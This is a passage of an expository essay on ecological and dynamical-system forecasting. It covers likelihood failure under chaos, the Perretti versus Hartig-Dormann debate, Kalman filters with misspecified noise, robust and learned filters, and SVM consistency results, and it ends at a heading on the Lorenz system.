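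For the logistic map, the prediction t years ahead from a known starting population is a polynomial in the growth rate r, with degree 2^t − 1. The prediction is linear in r for the first year and cubic for the second. The degree reaches 15 by the fourth year and 1,023 by the tenth, when the prediction can rise and fall hundreds of times as r varies. Not all of these turns lie in the range of plausible growth rates, but there are enough in the chaotic range to give the likelihood many narrow peaks. A search that climbs uphill from a poor first guess will usually stop on the wrong peak.

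In *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems*, Wood (2010) describes the same problem for models with process noise. Tiny changes in the parameters or the random disturbances drastically alter the population's path. The joint probability of the data and the disturbances amplifies this sensitivity so much that the probability is useless for measuring how well a model fits. Wood adds that the problem is nearly as bad in systems close to chaos.

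Noise can also make a false value of r fit better than the true one. Suppose a population follows the logistic map with r = 3.7 and starts at 0.20. One forecaster knows r but puts the starting value at 0.21. Another wrongly chooses r = 2.88, for which the predicted population stays at 0.65, close to the average of the series. The table gives each forecaster's sum of squared errors over 15 years.

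| Years | True r = 3.7, start 5% too high | False r = 2.88, constant population |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.019 | 0.216 |
| 6–10 | 0.304 | 0.245 |
| 11–15 | 0.969 | 0.259 |
| Total | 1.292 | 0.720 |

For the first five years, the true value is more than ten times as accurate as the false one. By the last five years, the true value's predictions swing as widely as the real population but at the wrong times, which produces larger errors than predicting no swings at all. Over the whole record, the false value appears to fit better.

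The first forecaster could remove the error by moving the start to exactly 0.20, but over a long record the adjustment has to be very precise. The Lyapunov exponent of the map at r = 3.7 is about 0.35, so 50 steps magnify a small error roughly 40 million times. If there is also process noise, no undisturbed path of the model can follow the real population for 50 steps, whatever its starting value, because a disturbance of half a percent grows to the size of the population's normal swings in about a dozen steps.

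Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, trace this explanation to two earlier papers. Pisarenko and Sornette (2004) studied how to estimate the parameters of chaotic series, and Judd (2007) argued that maximum likelihood fails for chaotic systems. With enough noise in the process or the measurements, the true chaotic parameters can have a lower likelihood than false ones that produce a stable path.

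### The correct model loses

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) asked whether a correct model, fitted with commonly used statistical techniques, forecasts better than simple methods that have no equations for the population. They called this a "rather conservative challenge", because in practice ecologists do not have the correct model. They used experimental data and data simulated from four population models, the simplest of which was the logistic map.

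To fit the models, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard tool of Bayesian statistics. An MCMC program moves through possible parameter values and population histories, visiting those with a higher posterior probability more often. The samples it records therefore approximate the posterior distribution.

The fitted parameters were often far from the known ones. This made the forecasts inaccurate, and anyone who used the fitted models to understand the populations would have drawn false conclusions. The most accurate short-term forecasts came from state-space reconstruction, a method related to analog forecasting that matches runs of values. Perretti and colleagues gave it only one series from each system, even when the system had several interacting variables. They concluded that "a flexible model-free approach may be the most promising way forward".

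State-space reconstruction avoids the problem that makes the likelihood fail, because it doesn't have to fit a single trajectory to the whole record. It estimates only what tends to follow a short run of values, over which chaos has little time to amplify small differences.

### Cutting the record into short pieces

Hartig and Dormann replied that the problem was how Perretti and colleagues had fitted the models. They tested this claim on the same chaotic case of the logistic map, with r = 3.7, K = 1, process noise of 0.005 and observation noise of 0.2. Both kinds of noise multiply the population by a random factor, so an observation noise of 0.2 means a count is typically off by about 20%. They simulated 50 data sets of 100 counts each, fitted the model to the first 50 counts and tested its forecasts on the other 50.

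In Hartig and Dormann's reconstruction of the original fit, the MCMC program estimated the population in each of the 50 years along with r, K and the size of the observation noise, with the process noise fixed at its true value. The estimates of r were too low and mostly fell in the range where the population is stable. A stable population cannot produce the large swings in the data, so the program overestimated the observation noise to account for them. In the 15-year example above, a model with a constant population would need an observation noise of about 0.46, more than twice the true value, to cover both the real swings and the 20% counting errors.

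Hartig and Dormann used the alternative from Pisarenko and Sornette, cutting the 50 counts into ten pieces of five and giving each its own unknown starting population. All ten pieces shared the same r, K and observation noise. Within a piece the model runs for only four steps, so a small error in the starting value has little time to grow. It is hard to estimate r from one piece, as the comparison of 3.7 with 3.2 showed, but all ten together can clearly distinguish the two values.

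This change removed nearly all the bias and made the computation much easier. The original fit needed 5 million iterations after a million preparatory steps, while the new one needed 300,000 after 120,000. When Hartig and Dormann varied the true growth rate from 3.2 to 3.9, the original method became clearly biased as soon as the population entered the chaotic range, and the new method greatly improved the estimates.

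They then compared forecasts made with the biased estimates, the new estimates and the true parameter values. They measured error as RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the test series, so a forecast that always gives the mean scores about 1. Forecasts from the new estimates were only slightly worse than those from the true values. Forecasts from the biased estimates had larger errors than those from the true values at short range but smaller errors at long range, where a correct chaotic model has larger errors than a forecast of the mean. A forecaster who compared only long-range errors would therefore have preferred the biased growth rate.

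Hartig and Dormann acknowledge that cutting the record into pieces does not give strictly the true likelihood, because it ignores that each piece starts where the previous one ended. The forecaster also has to estimate ten starting populations instead of one. Longer pieces bring back the jagged likelihood, while shorter ones leave fewer counts from which to estimate each starting population. A sensible length depends on how fast errors grow. At a Lyapunov exponent of 0.35, a small error grows about fourfold in four steps and about a thousandfold in 20.

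### Was the likelihood wrong, or the search?

Hartig and Dormann blame the bias on the likelihood, but a rough calculation suggests that the MCMC program's search may have been more at fault. The data could be explained by either a constant population with an observation noise of 0.46 or the true chaotic path with an observation noise of 0.2. The true path's smaller errors raise the log-likelihood by ln(0.46/0.2), or about 0.8 per count. However, the small fraction of possible chaotic paths that stay close to the data shrinks by a factor of e^0.35 with each step, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.35 per count. The true growth rate still gains nearly 0.5 per count, or more than 20 units over the whole record, which is overwhelming evidence in its favour.

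By this reckoning, a method that properly weighed every possible population history would find the right growth rate. Comparing single paths, as in the 15-year table, gives the opposite impression because it ignores histories that start slightly differently or are slightly disturbed along the way.

The MCMC program has to change r and the population history together. If it has reached r = 2.9 and a nearly constant population, moving r to 3.7 while keeping that history gives a very poor fit. It would have to change almost all of the 50 population values at once, in a pattern it can't easily find. Hartig and Dormann noticed that the original fit explored the possible values very slowly, and suspected that the sampling program was at fault. When the data are split into short pieces, the program only has to find ten histories of five years each, which it can change one at a time.

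The remedy depends on whether the error comes from the likelihood or the search. If the search failed, a forecaster could keep the full likelihood and use a more capable algorithm, but if the likelihood has its maximum at the wrong value, a better search would only find that value faster. The forecaster can't tell from the estimate alone which of these has happened.

### Matching the pattern instead of the path

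Another remedy, Wood's method, reduces the data to summary statistics, such as the average population, the size of its swings and the correlation between one year and the next. It simulates the model many times for each candidate set of parameters and uses the simulated statistics to estimate how probable the observed ones are. Two chaotic paths with the same r soon differ in every year, but their statistics remain similar, so the likelihood is much smoother than one based on a year-by-year comparison.

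In the 15-year example, the population has a mean of 0.65, a standard deviation of 0.22 and a correlation of −0.72 between successive years, meaning that high years tend to precede low ones. A simulation with r = 2.88, the false value that did best in the year-by-year comparison, matches the mean but hardly varies. If the forecaster adds enough observation noise to match the standard deviation, the correlation between successive years stays close to zero, so r = 2.88 fails the comparison of summary statistics.

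Summary statistics discard information about timing, so they help to estimate r but not the current population. The forecaster still needs a filter for that. The choice of statistics also matters, because they can only help to estimate parameters that affect them.

*Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) instead reduces the number of parameters to learn by keeping some of the model's equations and replacing the others with data-based predictions. For instance, a forecaster who trusts the equation for adult beetles but not the one for larvae could predict the larvae from records and estimate only the parameters of the adult equation. The paper reports better short-term forecasts when the parameters are very uncertain, but the method needs enough past data to replace the missing equations.

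### What each side established

Perretti and colleagues' result still holds for the commonly used techniques they asked about. Hartig and Dormann reproduced the bias and agreed that it was an important problem, which might go unnoticed in real data because nobody knows the true parameters. An ecologist who fitted a correct chaotic model in the usual way in 2013 could easily have made worse forecasts than one who used no equations.

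The poor forecasts came from a poor estimate of r, so they do not establish the broader claim in the paper's title that model-free forecasting outperforms the correct model. On the logistic map, the same equations and the same number of counts gave nearly unbiased estimates after a small change to the fitting method.

Hartig and Dormann's claim to have reversed the result is less secure. They compared their errors with those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods, rather than running those methods themselves. The published errors came from other simulated data sets. This may be good enough to detect a large difference, but a direct comparison would apply both methods to the same series.

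They also tested only one of the four population models, the logistic map, and conjectured that the others would behave the same way. The logistic map is the most favourable case for short pieces because each piece has only one unknown starting value. With ten pieces, the forecaster must estimate ten starting values and three parameters from 50 counts. A beetle model with larvae, pupae and adults has three starting values per piece, or 30 in total, and more parameters. If the ecologist counts only the adults, the five counts in each piece may be too few to estimate the starting values of all three life stages. Longer pieces would help but would reintroduce some of the difficulty caused by chaos.

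The test favored the equations in two other ways. Hartig and Dormann fixed the process noise at the correct size, and they started each test forecast from the true population instead of a noisy count. The second choice followed Perretti and colleagues' procedure, so it does not explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. Because of it, the errors reflect wrong parameters but not a wrong starting population, which a real forecaster would also face.

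### The rejoinder about true models

Perretti and colleagues answered that a true model is a myth. Real populations always differ from the equations used to describe them, so a fitting method that works when the equations are correct may not help in the field. This is a strong point in favour of data-based methods, but it is a different argument from the one their original experiment was designed to support. That experiment used correct equations to show that even these forecast worse than data-based methods. Once a better fit removes that result, the case for data-based methods rests on structural error, which simulations from correct models cannot measure.

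Unobserved variables are a common source of structural error. *noise nonlinearity model free prediction* (2018), a set of notes on Munch's website, argues that ecologists often treat nonrandom influences as random because their data are incomplete. A plot of each year's population against the next year's can look noisy enough to justify a model with process noise, even when part of the scatter comes from an unmeasured variable.

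For example, suppose that next year's population depends on crowding in the previous year:

z(t+1) = 2.2 z(t) (1 − z(t−1))

If the population is 0.5 now and was 0.4 last year, it will be 0.66 next year. If it was 0.6 last year, it will be 0.44. The ordinary logistic map uses only the present value, so a forecaster who fits it has to treat the difference as noise. State-space reconstruction uses the last two values and can learn the difference from records, even if no one suspects that crowding acts with a delay. Splitting the record into pieces would not fix the logistic map, because the equation itself is wrong.

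In this example, an ecologist who suspected the delay could add it to the equation, which would then need far less data than a method that has to learn the whole relationship. The argument is therefore most persuasive when the record is long and the ecologist has little idea what is missing.

*Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* combines both arguments. It warns that forecasters with too little knowledge may choose an overly simple model, and that a well-tuned model-free method may outperform even the correct model. Given Hartig and Dormann's reply, the second claim should be limited to cases where the correct model is badly fitted.

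### Detecting a bad fit

*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* accepts both reasons why equations can forecast worse than nonparametric methods, unstable estimation and a wrong model, but argues that ecologists should still use them. Its main reason is that a forecaster can often tell when a fitted model is unreliable. In Bayesian model checking, the forecaster simulates new records from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. If the real record has features that almost never appear in the simulations, something is wrong with the fit or the equations.

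Such a check could have caught the bias that Hartig and Dormann found. In the 15-year example, adding 20% counting errors weakens the correlation between successive years from −0.72 to about −0.5. The biased fit has a stable population and large counting errors, so records simulated from it would have correlations near zero. With 50 counts, chance typically moves such a correlation by about 0.14 in either direction, so the biased fit would be very unlikely to produce a value of −0.5. Checking only the average population would have missed the problem, because the biased fit gets the average right.

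The paper also argues that forecasters can estimate the uncertainty of forecasts from a model that passes the checks, while the reliability of data-based forecasts is unknown. They can simulate many artificial records from the model, forecast each one and measure the size of the errors. The paper illustrates this with the theta-logistic model, which Perretti and colleagues had also used. This model is a version of logistic growth with an extra parameter for how sharply crowding takes effect.

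That contrast goes too far, because a forecaster can test any method, even one without equations, by holding back the later part of a record, predicting it and measuring the errors, as Costantini and Kunst did with autoregressions. This test leaves less data for fitting and provides little evidence about conditions that the record does not contain. Simulations from a fitted model can cover such conditions, but only if the equations still hold there. Passing a check is also weaker evidence than failing one, since a short and noisy record may be compatible with several wrong models.

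### Evidence from real populations

Comparisons on real data are less clear because nobody knows the true equations. Simple equations did well in one case, the Canadian lynx series, a 114-year record that statisticians have long used to test forecasting methods. In *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012), Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted a predator–prey model to the first 80 years and predicted the remaining 34. They used a weakly informative prior, which gently discourages implausible parameter values without fixing them.

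Their RMSE was 1,480, compared with 1,600 for a standard autoregression that switches between two sets of coefficients and has more than twice as many parameters. The difference of about 7.5% comes from one series and one way of dividing it, so it is weak evidence that equations are better in general. But it shows that a simplified model of a real population can forecast as well as a flexible statistical one. The prior may have helped, since it keeps the estimates away from extreme values that happen to fit a short record.

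In 2026, the argument over fixed equations turned to measuring how species affect one another. In *Reply to Ernst and Spaak*, Nguyen, Pomati and Rohr (2026) defend the LV-map, a method built on the Lotka–Volterra equations for interacting species. Ernst and Spaak had used a system with three levels of the food chain to argue that the LV-map fails when a predator's feeding rate does not rise in proportion to its prey. They preferred the S-map, a data-based method that fits a separate linear regression around each state of the system, giving more weight to similar past states.

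Nguyen and colleagues reply that the LV-map handles such feeding rates well, and that Ernst and Spaak reversed the sign of the species' interactions in part of their calculation. The exchange is about estimates of interactions, not forecast accuracy. But as in 2013, a method's apparent failure depended partly on how its critics had applied it. This is a reason to check the fitting procedure before concluding that the equations are at fault.

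## Forecasting when the noise is not known

When Hartig and Dormann fitted the logistic map, they fixed the process noise at its true size. A forecaster with real data has to guess or estimate that number, and can get the noise wrong in four ways. They may assume that all the noise is smaller than it is. They may split it wrongly, treating real changes in the duck population as counting errors, as happened in the biased logistic fits. They may give it the wrong shape, assuming bell-shaped errors when a few counts are wildly wrong or when large errors mostly go in one direction. Or they may treat each year's counting error as independent of the last when the same crew undercounts for years. A mistake about size alone makes only the stated uncertainty wrong, while the others can also make the point forecast less accurate.

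### How much weight a new measurement gets

In the first duck forecast, the filter closed a third of the gap between the predicted population and the count. That fraction is the Kalman gain. For a single state measured directly, it is

gain = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the error in the predicted state and R is the variance of the observation noise. If the two are equal, the filter moves halfway to the measurement. Each measurement reduces P to (1 − gain) × P, and the next prediction raises it again. Kurt and Orguner (2025), in *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies*, give the same steps in matrix form for states with several components.

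A Kalman filter computes its error variance from the assumed model, without using the measurements, so a long run of large forecast errors does not change it. If the model is wrong, the computed variance generally differs from the actual one.

A random walk shows how large the difference can be. The state changes by a random amount at each step, and the forecaster measures it with error:

z(t) = z(t−1) + process noise of variance Q

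x(t) = z(t) + observation noise of variance R

Each prediction now adds Q to P. After many steps, this increase equals the decrease from each observation, which gives P² = Q(P + R). If Q is 0.1 and R is 1, then P is 0.370 and the gain is 0.270.

### A filter with too little process noise

Suppose the forecaster assumes a process variance of 0.01 when the true value is 0.1, but uses the correct observation variance of 1. The filter then calculates an error variance of 0.105 for its one-step prediction of the state, and its gain falls to 0.095. After a sudden change in the state, it needs seven measurements to close half the gap between its estimate and the new state, compared with just over two for the correct filter.

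The actual error variance, M, follows from how the error changes at each step. The filter keeps a share (1 − gain) of its old error, takes in a share of the new observation noise, and misses the new process noise:

M = (1 − gain)² M + gain² × 1 + 0.1

With a gain of 0.095, M is 0.602, nearly six times the stated variance. The best possible value of M is 0.370. A 90% interval would contain the state only 51% of the time.

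Forecasts of the next observation look much better because they also include the observation noise, for which the forecaster uses the correct variance. Each further step ahead adds 0.1 to the true variance but only 0.01 to the variance the forecaster states.

| Steps ahead | Best possible error variance | Actual error variance | Excess | Stated error variance | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
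| 1 | 1.370 | 1.602 | 17% | 1.105 | 83% |
| 10 | 2.270 | 2.502 | 10% | 1.195 | 74% |
| 50 | 6.270 | 6.502 | 4% | 1.595 | 58% |

The wrong gain adds the same 0.23 to the error variance at every horizon, so its relative effect on accuracy shrinks as unavoidable noise builds up. But the forecast intervals get worse at longer horizons, and at 50 steps the stated standard deviation is half what it should be. Checking only the RMSE of long-range forecasts would miss almost all of this.

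Assuming ten times too much process noise reduces accuracy by about as much. The gain rises to 0.618, so the filter responds too strongly to measurement errors, and the one-step-ahead error variance is 14% above the optimum. But the intervals are now too wide, and at 50 steps ahead the stated standard deviation is nearly three times the actual one.

The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. If the forecaster divides the variances Q and R and the variance of the starting estimate by four, every point forecast stays the same and every stated standard deviation halves.

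Kurt and Orguner treat a harder case, in which the state follows a fixed path that the assumed model does not describe, such as the recorded track of an aircraft. They split the mean squared error into a part from measurement noise and a squared bias. For example, suppose the state climbs by exactly 0.1 at every step while the filter assumes a random walk. With a gain of 0.095, the predictions lag the state by 1.05 on average, so the squared bias is 1.11, and the noise adds 0.05. With a gain of 0.270, the squared bias is 0.14 and the noise adds 0.16. The lower gain smooths the measurements better, but its total error is much larger because its predictions lag further behind.

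### What the misses reveal

A forecaster never sees the true state but can see how far each new measurement falls from its prediction. If the linear model and its noise variances are right, these prediction errors are uncorrelated over time and their average square equals the stated variance. The table shows what happens in the random-walk example when one assumption fails. In the last row, the observation errors have a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next, but the filter treats them as independent.

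| The forecaster's mistake | Average squared miss divided by stated variance | Correlation between successive misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Both variances four times too small | 4 | 0 |
| Process variance ten times too small | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Process variance ten times too large | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Dependent errors treated as independent | 0.56 | 0.60 |

If only the overall noise level is wrong, the forecast errors are too large or too small for the filter's predicted variance, but they stay uncorrelated. Successive errors become correlated when the split between process and measurement noise is wrong, because a filter that responds too slowly lags behind the state for several steps and one that responds too strongly keeps overshooting. With 100 measurements, chance shifts the estimated correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so a value of 0.28 is fairly clear evidence of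 a problem.

The last row is the most misleading. The actual variance of the filter's state error is 0.81, more than twice the calculated 0.37, yet its errors in predicting measurements are smaller than calculated, which suggests that it overestimates its uncertainty. The filter follows the persistent measurement error, which helps it predict the next measurement but moves its estimate away from the true state. One remedy is to treat the measurement error as another hidden quantity that changes gradually and estimate it together with the state.

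Even this remedy fails if the measurement error is constant. If every reading is 2 too high, the filter settles 2 above the true state, and the gaps between its forecasts and the readings look the same as they would without the bias. Only a measurement from another source can reveal the bias.

The split between the two noises is also hard to estimate from short-term changes. The variance of the difference between successive measurements is 2.10 in the true process and 2.01 in the assumed model. For measurements 50 steps apart, it is 7.0 in the true process and 2.5 in the assumed model. A forecaster therefore needs a record long enough to contain many slow changes, even to forecast only the next step.

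### Outliers

In a linear system, a Kalman filter's stated variance is correct for noise of any shape, as long as the process and measurement noise both average zero, have the assumed variances and are uncorrelated over time. Skewed errors then make the intervals fail more often on one side than the other, but do not bias the point forecasts. Outliers make the stated variance too low when forecasters set R from the ordinary errors, as they usually do. If 5% of measurements have errors with 25 times the ordinary variance, the overall variance is 2.2 times the ordinary one. Raising R to match would correct the stated variance but make the filter give too little weight to the good measurements.

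In *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, Reimann and Reich (2026) tested how badly outliers damage standard and robust filters. They simulated an object moving in two dimensions and replaced up to a quarter of the ordinary measurement errors with errors 2.5 to 27.5 times as large. In the worst case, the true error variance was about 190 times the variance the filters assumed. They also ran a harder test on the Lorenz-96 system, a chaotic model of 40 variables arranged in a circle like points on a line of latitude. This test used ensemble Kalman filters, which run several copies of the model and use their spread to estimate the uncertainty of the prediction. The table shows the percentage of the time that 90% intervals contained the true value, taking the median over all levels of contamination.

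| Filter | Tracking, no outliers | Tracking, median | Lorenz-96, no outliers | Lorenz-96, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 | 64 | 92 | 12 |
| Score matching | 86 | 86 | 92 | 91 |
| Weighted likelihood | 92 | 92 | 98 | 98 |

The standard filter's coverage fell as low as 27% in tracking and 6% on Lorenz-96. It fell further on Lorenz-96 because that system is chaotic, so a bad measurement can make the filter lose track of the true state altogether. In the linear tracking system, the filter gradually recovers.

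Both robust filters give less weight to surprising measurements. The weighted-likelihood filter, which Duran-Martin and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by raising the assumed observation variance whenever the miss is large. Reimann and Reich's own filter uses a method called diffusion score matching, which replaces R with

R × ½ × (1 + d²/c)

Here d² is the squared miss divided by its stated variance, and c is a threshold, by default the number of measurements taken at each step. The filter also shifts the measurement slightly away from the prediction. Because of the ½, a measurement that agrees closely with the prediction counts up to twice as much as in a Kalman filter. Reimann and Reich suggest that this extra information helps the filter keep tracking chaotic systems, where discarding too many measurements is dangerous.

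In the random-walk example, a false reading 10 above the prediction moves the correct Kalman filter by 2.7 and the score-matching filter by only 0.1. But the score-matching filter adjusts too much to ordinary readings. A reading 1 away from the prediction moves it by 0.55, twice as far as it moves the Kalman filter, so its default threshold suits a system with many measurements better than this one.

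Reimann and Reich prove that a single measurement can move the estimate only by a limited amount, and that the effect of an outlier shrinks to zero as the outlier grows. Their method still assumes that the ordinary errors are Gaussian with a known variance and that the equations for the system are correct. When the noise is as the standard filter assumes, that filter remains the best choice, although the score-matching filter performed almost as well on Lorenz-96.

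A forecaster can also assume a heavier-tailed distribution from the start, such as the Laplace distribution, which Bornn and colleagues compared with the Gaussian on the Lorenz system. This helps only if the forecaster has some idea of how the noise differs from Gaussian noise.

### When the surprising measurement is right

A large forecast error can also mean that the system has changed. A filter that rejects the measurement then loses the first evidence of the change, and may reject the next few measurements too. Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, propose a filter whose uncertainty grows when a measurement is far from its forecast. This does not require determining first whether the measurement or the model is wrong.

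A standard Bayesian update averages the log probability of the measurement given each possible state. Shen and colleagues instead average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. This favors a spread-out distribution of states when no single state near the prediction can explain the measurement. A second term keeps the new distribution close to the old one.

The random-walk example shows how the three approaches differ. Each filter starts with an estimate of 0, a stated variance of 0.370 and the correct noise variances, and then receives a reading of 10. In one case, the reading is false. In the other, the state has jumped to 10, and the next three readings are also 10.

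| Filter | Shift caused by one false reading | Distance from the true state after four correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Score matching | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Predictively oriented | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The predictively oriented filter's estimate moves only 0.6 after the first reading, but its stated variance rises to 4.8, while the Kalman filter's falls to 0.27. The higher variance gives later readings more weight, so by the third reading its estimate has moved further than the Kalman filter's. The score-matching filter treats each reading as another outlier, and its estimate has barely moved after four.

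Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 500 simulations of an object moving in two dimensions. A weighted-likelihood filter located the object most accurately when only the measurement noise had heavy tails, but the predictively oriented filter did better when the process noise had heavy tails or the object's velocity changed abruptly. On a 60-variable Lorenz-96 system whose driving force switched between two unknown settings, two outlier-resistant filters performed worse than a standard one because they repeatedly rejected correct measurements.

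The new filter needs no tuning, but it took 10 to 20 times as long to run as a Kalman filter in these experiments. It also starts from the forecaster's own equations and noise variances. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that its theoretical properties are not yet well understood. Its advantage is greatest when the forecaster does not know which part of the model is wrong. If the instrument is known to fail occasionally and the system never jumps, an outlier-resistant filter is the better choice.

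### Learning the corrections from data

A forecaster with past records of the true state can train a neural network to correct a filter. KalmanNet, an early design from 2022, replaces the formula for the gain with a network. It does not need the noise variances, but it provides no variance for its estimates. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) keeps the standard unscented filter and adds two networks. One adjusts the process and observation variances at each step, to between a tenth and 50 times the values the forecaster supplied. The other makes a limited correction to the gain to compensate for errors in the equations. Training rewards both accurate estimates and stated variances that match the actual errors.

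Ko and Shafieezadeh compared the filters on three simulated systems, each with 2,400 training runs. Their design reduced RMSE by 26% to 50% compared with the standard unscented filter. The largest reduction came on a chaotic Lorenz system where the noise variances were correct but the equations had the wrong parameters, so better knowledge of the noise cannot be the only source of the gain.

In another of these systems, a radar tracked a turning target, and 10% of the radar's readings contained large extra errors. The table gives the position RMSE in metres.

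| Method | Ordinary readings | Readings with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 52 | 355 |
| Standard unscented filter | 90 | 115 |
| KalmanNet | 53 | 355 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 | 93 |

KalmanNet had learned to follow the radar almost exactly, which worked well for ordinary readings but carried every large radar error into its output. The newer design was less accurate on ordinary readings and far more accurate on bad ones. An average over all readings would hide this trade-off.

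The last test used 11 real drone flights. For each flight, Ko and Shafieezadeh trained the networks on the other ten and tested them on that one. The new filter reduced the average position error from 0.55 to 0.43 metres. Its stated uncertainty improved much more. Regions that should have contained the true state 95% of the time did so 2.8% of the time for the standard filter, 53.9% for a Bayesian version of KalmanNet and 91.2% for the new filter.

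These flights also violated the assumption of independent errors. The velocity measurements came from adding up the drone's accelerometer readings over time, so their errors accumulated. The filter used the same accelerometer to predict the drone's motion, so errors in the prediction and the measurement could share a cause, but the standard filter treats them as unrelated. Ko and Shafieezadeh did not measure how much of the filter's overconfidence came from this violation, since the noise variances and the equations of motion were wrong too.

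The learned filter still needs a correct function linking the state to the measurements, reasonable starting values for the noise variances, and training data with known states. Ecologists would rarely have such data, because nobody knows the true number of ducks in past years. The training also checks the variance of each component of the state separately, so the filter's covariances between components can still be wrong.

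### Whether errors build up in a wrong filter

A filter with wrong noise variances introduces a new error at every step, but these errors do not necessarily accumulate. In the random-walk example, each update still removes 9.5% of the existing error despite the wrong gain, so the error variance settles at 0.602. If the forecaster assumes no process noise, the gain shrinks towards zero and the estimate becomes the average of all past measurements. After 100 measurements, the actual error variance is about 3.3 and still growing, while the filter calculates a variance of 0.01.

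*An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering Under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for nonlinear systems. It compares a filter that has the wrong dynamics with the ideal filter on the same measurements. The distance between the two filters is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

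Let ε be the largest distance that the wrong dynamics can create in a single step. Let C be an upper limit on the share of an existing distance that survives one round of prediction and correction. If C is below 1 and corrections do not increase the distance on average, the contributions from past steps add up to at most ε + Cε + C²ε and so on. In the long run, the average distance is therefore no more than

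ε / (1 − C)

The effect of a wrong starting estimate disappears over time, but wrong dynamics keep adding error. With ε = 0.02 and C = 0.8, the limit is 0.1. With C = 0.99 it is 2, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. In the random-walk example, ε is about 0.50 for the assumed and true process noise, so the limit is informative only if C is below 0.5. The theorem therefore identifies what keeps errors small, but often cannot show that they are small in a particular case.

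Corrections can also increase the difference between two filters, even when both use the right probabilities for the measurement. González and colleagues show that this can happen on average, not only after an unlucky measurement. For a single state with Gaussian predictions, they prove that it does not happen on average if the wrong filter's predicted variance is at least as large as the ideal filter's. The filter with too little process noise fails this condition because its predicted variance is 0.105 and the ideal filter's is 0.370. This is a reason to assume too much process noise rather than too little when the true amount is uncertain, although the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

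The analysis assumes that the forecaster's model of the observation noise is exactly right. It therefore covers errors in the process variance and the equations, but not outliers, a wrong R or dependent measurement errors.

### Forecasting without a model of the noise

A data-based forecaster does not have to specify the noise, because the historical record already contains it. In the logistic map from the previous section, with r = 3.7, the population never exceeds 0.925 once it has settled into its normal range, but a noisy count might still be 0.95. Putting 0.95 into the true equation gives an impossible forecast of 0.18, since the real population never falls below 0.257. A method that averages what followed similar counts in the past would forecast a possible value, without using the equation or knowing how large the counting errors are.

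Steinwart and Anghel (2009), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines for Forecasting the Evolution of an Unknown*, prove that this kind of learning can succeed in general. They consider a system whose next state is a fixed but unknown function of its present state, with noise only in the observations. A support vector machine learns from a record of noisy observations to predict each one from the one before. As the record grows, its average loss on new observations converges in probability to the lowest that any forecast based on the present observation could achieve.

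The theorem has several conditions:

- The states stay within a bounded region, and F is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it never stretches the distance between two states by more than a fixed factor.
- The system has a single long-run pattern of behaviour, and the correlation between its present and future fades fast enough.
- The noise is bounded, is independent of the state, keeps the same statistical properties over time, and has dependence that also fades fast enough.

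A chaotic system can satisfy these conditions, because chaos often makes correlations fade quickly. The noise need not be Gaussian or even symmetric. If it also averages zero and is independent from one observation to the next, a support vector machine trained with squared error learns to forecast both the next observation and the next true state. The zero average is essential because if an instrument always reads 2 too high, the method learns to predict readings that are 2 too high, as a filter would.

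If the correlations and the dependence of the noise have finite sums over time, the forecaster needs to know nothing else about them. One schedule for adjusting the method works for every such system and noise. As the record grows, the forecaster reduces the penalty on complicated functions and narrows the range within which past situations count as similar. For a single measured variable, the proof allows a penalty proportional to n^(−0.15), where n is the number of observations. Going from a thousand observations to a million reduces this penalty only to about a third of its earlier value.

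### Why the theorem gives no assurance for a short record

The theorem describes what happens as the record grows without limit, not how many observations a forecaster needs to come within, say, 10% of the best possible error. Steinwart and Anghel explain that a result about how fast the error falls would need further assumptions about how smooth F is and how regular the noise is. They also note that slowly fading dependence in the noise slows learning, even if dependence in the system itself fades quickly. An ecologist with 50 annual counts therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that a support vector machine will forecast better than a badly tuned filter.

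The method also approaches the best forecast from the present observation alone, which is a lower benchmark than a filter's forecast from all the observations so far. Steinwart and Anghel expect that using more past observations would almost always lower the minimum error, but would also make the function harder to learn, because it would have more inputs. A forecaster with a finite record has to balance these two effects.

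The theorem also does not cover process noise, because it assumes that the system follows F exactly. This excludes the random walk and a duck population with random births and deaths. Steinwart and Anghel think the theorem could be extended to systems with process noise if their correlations still fade, but they leave this to later work. The theorem also excludes Gaussian observation noise, which is unbounded, although a real instrument's readings are always bounded.

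Some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. Steinwart and Anghel cite a result by the statistician Andrew Nobel on stationary ergodic processes, whose statistical properties stay the same over time and can all be determined from a single endless record. Nobel proved that no method can learn the best prediction rule for every such process, even with unlimited data.

Nobel's result concerns a rule that a forecaster learns from one record and then applies to new observations. A method can still succeed on a large class of processes, such as those in Steinwart and Anghel's theorem, but the result means that a data-based forecaster cannot avoid assumptions altogether. Instead of a filter's assumptions about the size and shape of the noise, the support vector machine requires that dependence on the past fades quickly enough, and a short record provides little evidence about how the system behaves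 over times longer than the record.

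## Known equations against historical data: an experiment on the Lorenz system

Forecasters often face unknown parameters, unknown noise and a limited record all at once. Bornn and colleagues varied all three in one simulation study. On six versions of a chaotic system, they compared filters that had the correct equations with support vector machines that had only past data. They concluded that historical data can give better forecasts than process knowledge when the forecaster has to learn the parameters and assumes the wrong noise. Their results support this for the filters they ran, but the comparison between the two methods was not on equal terms.

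### The Lorenz equations

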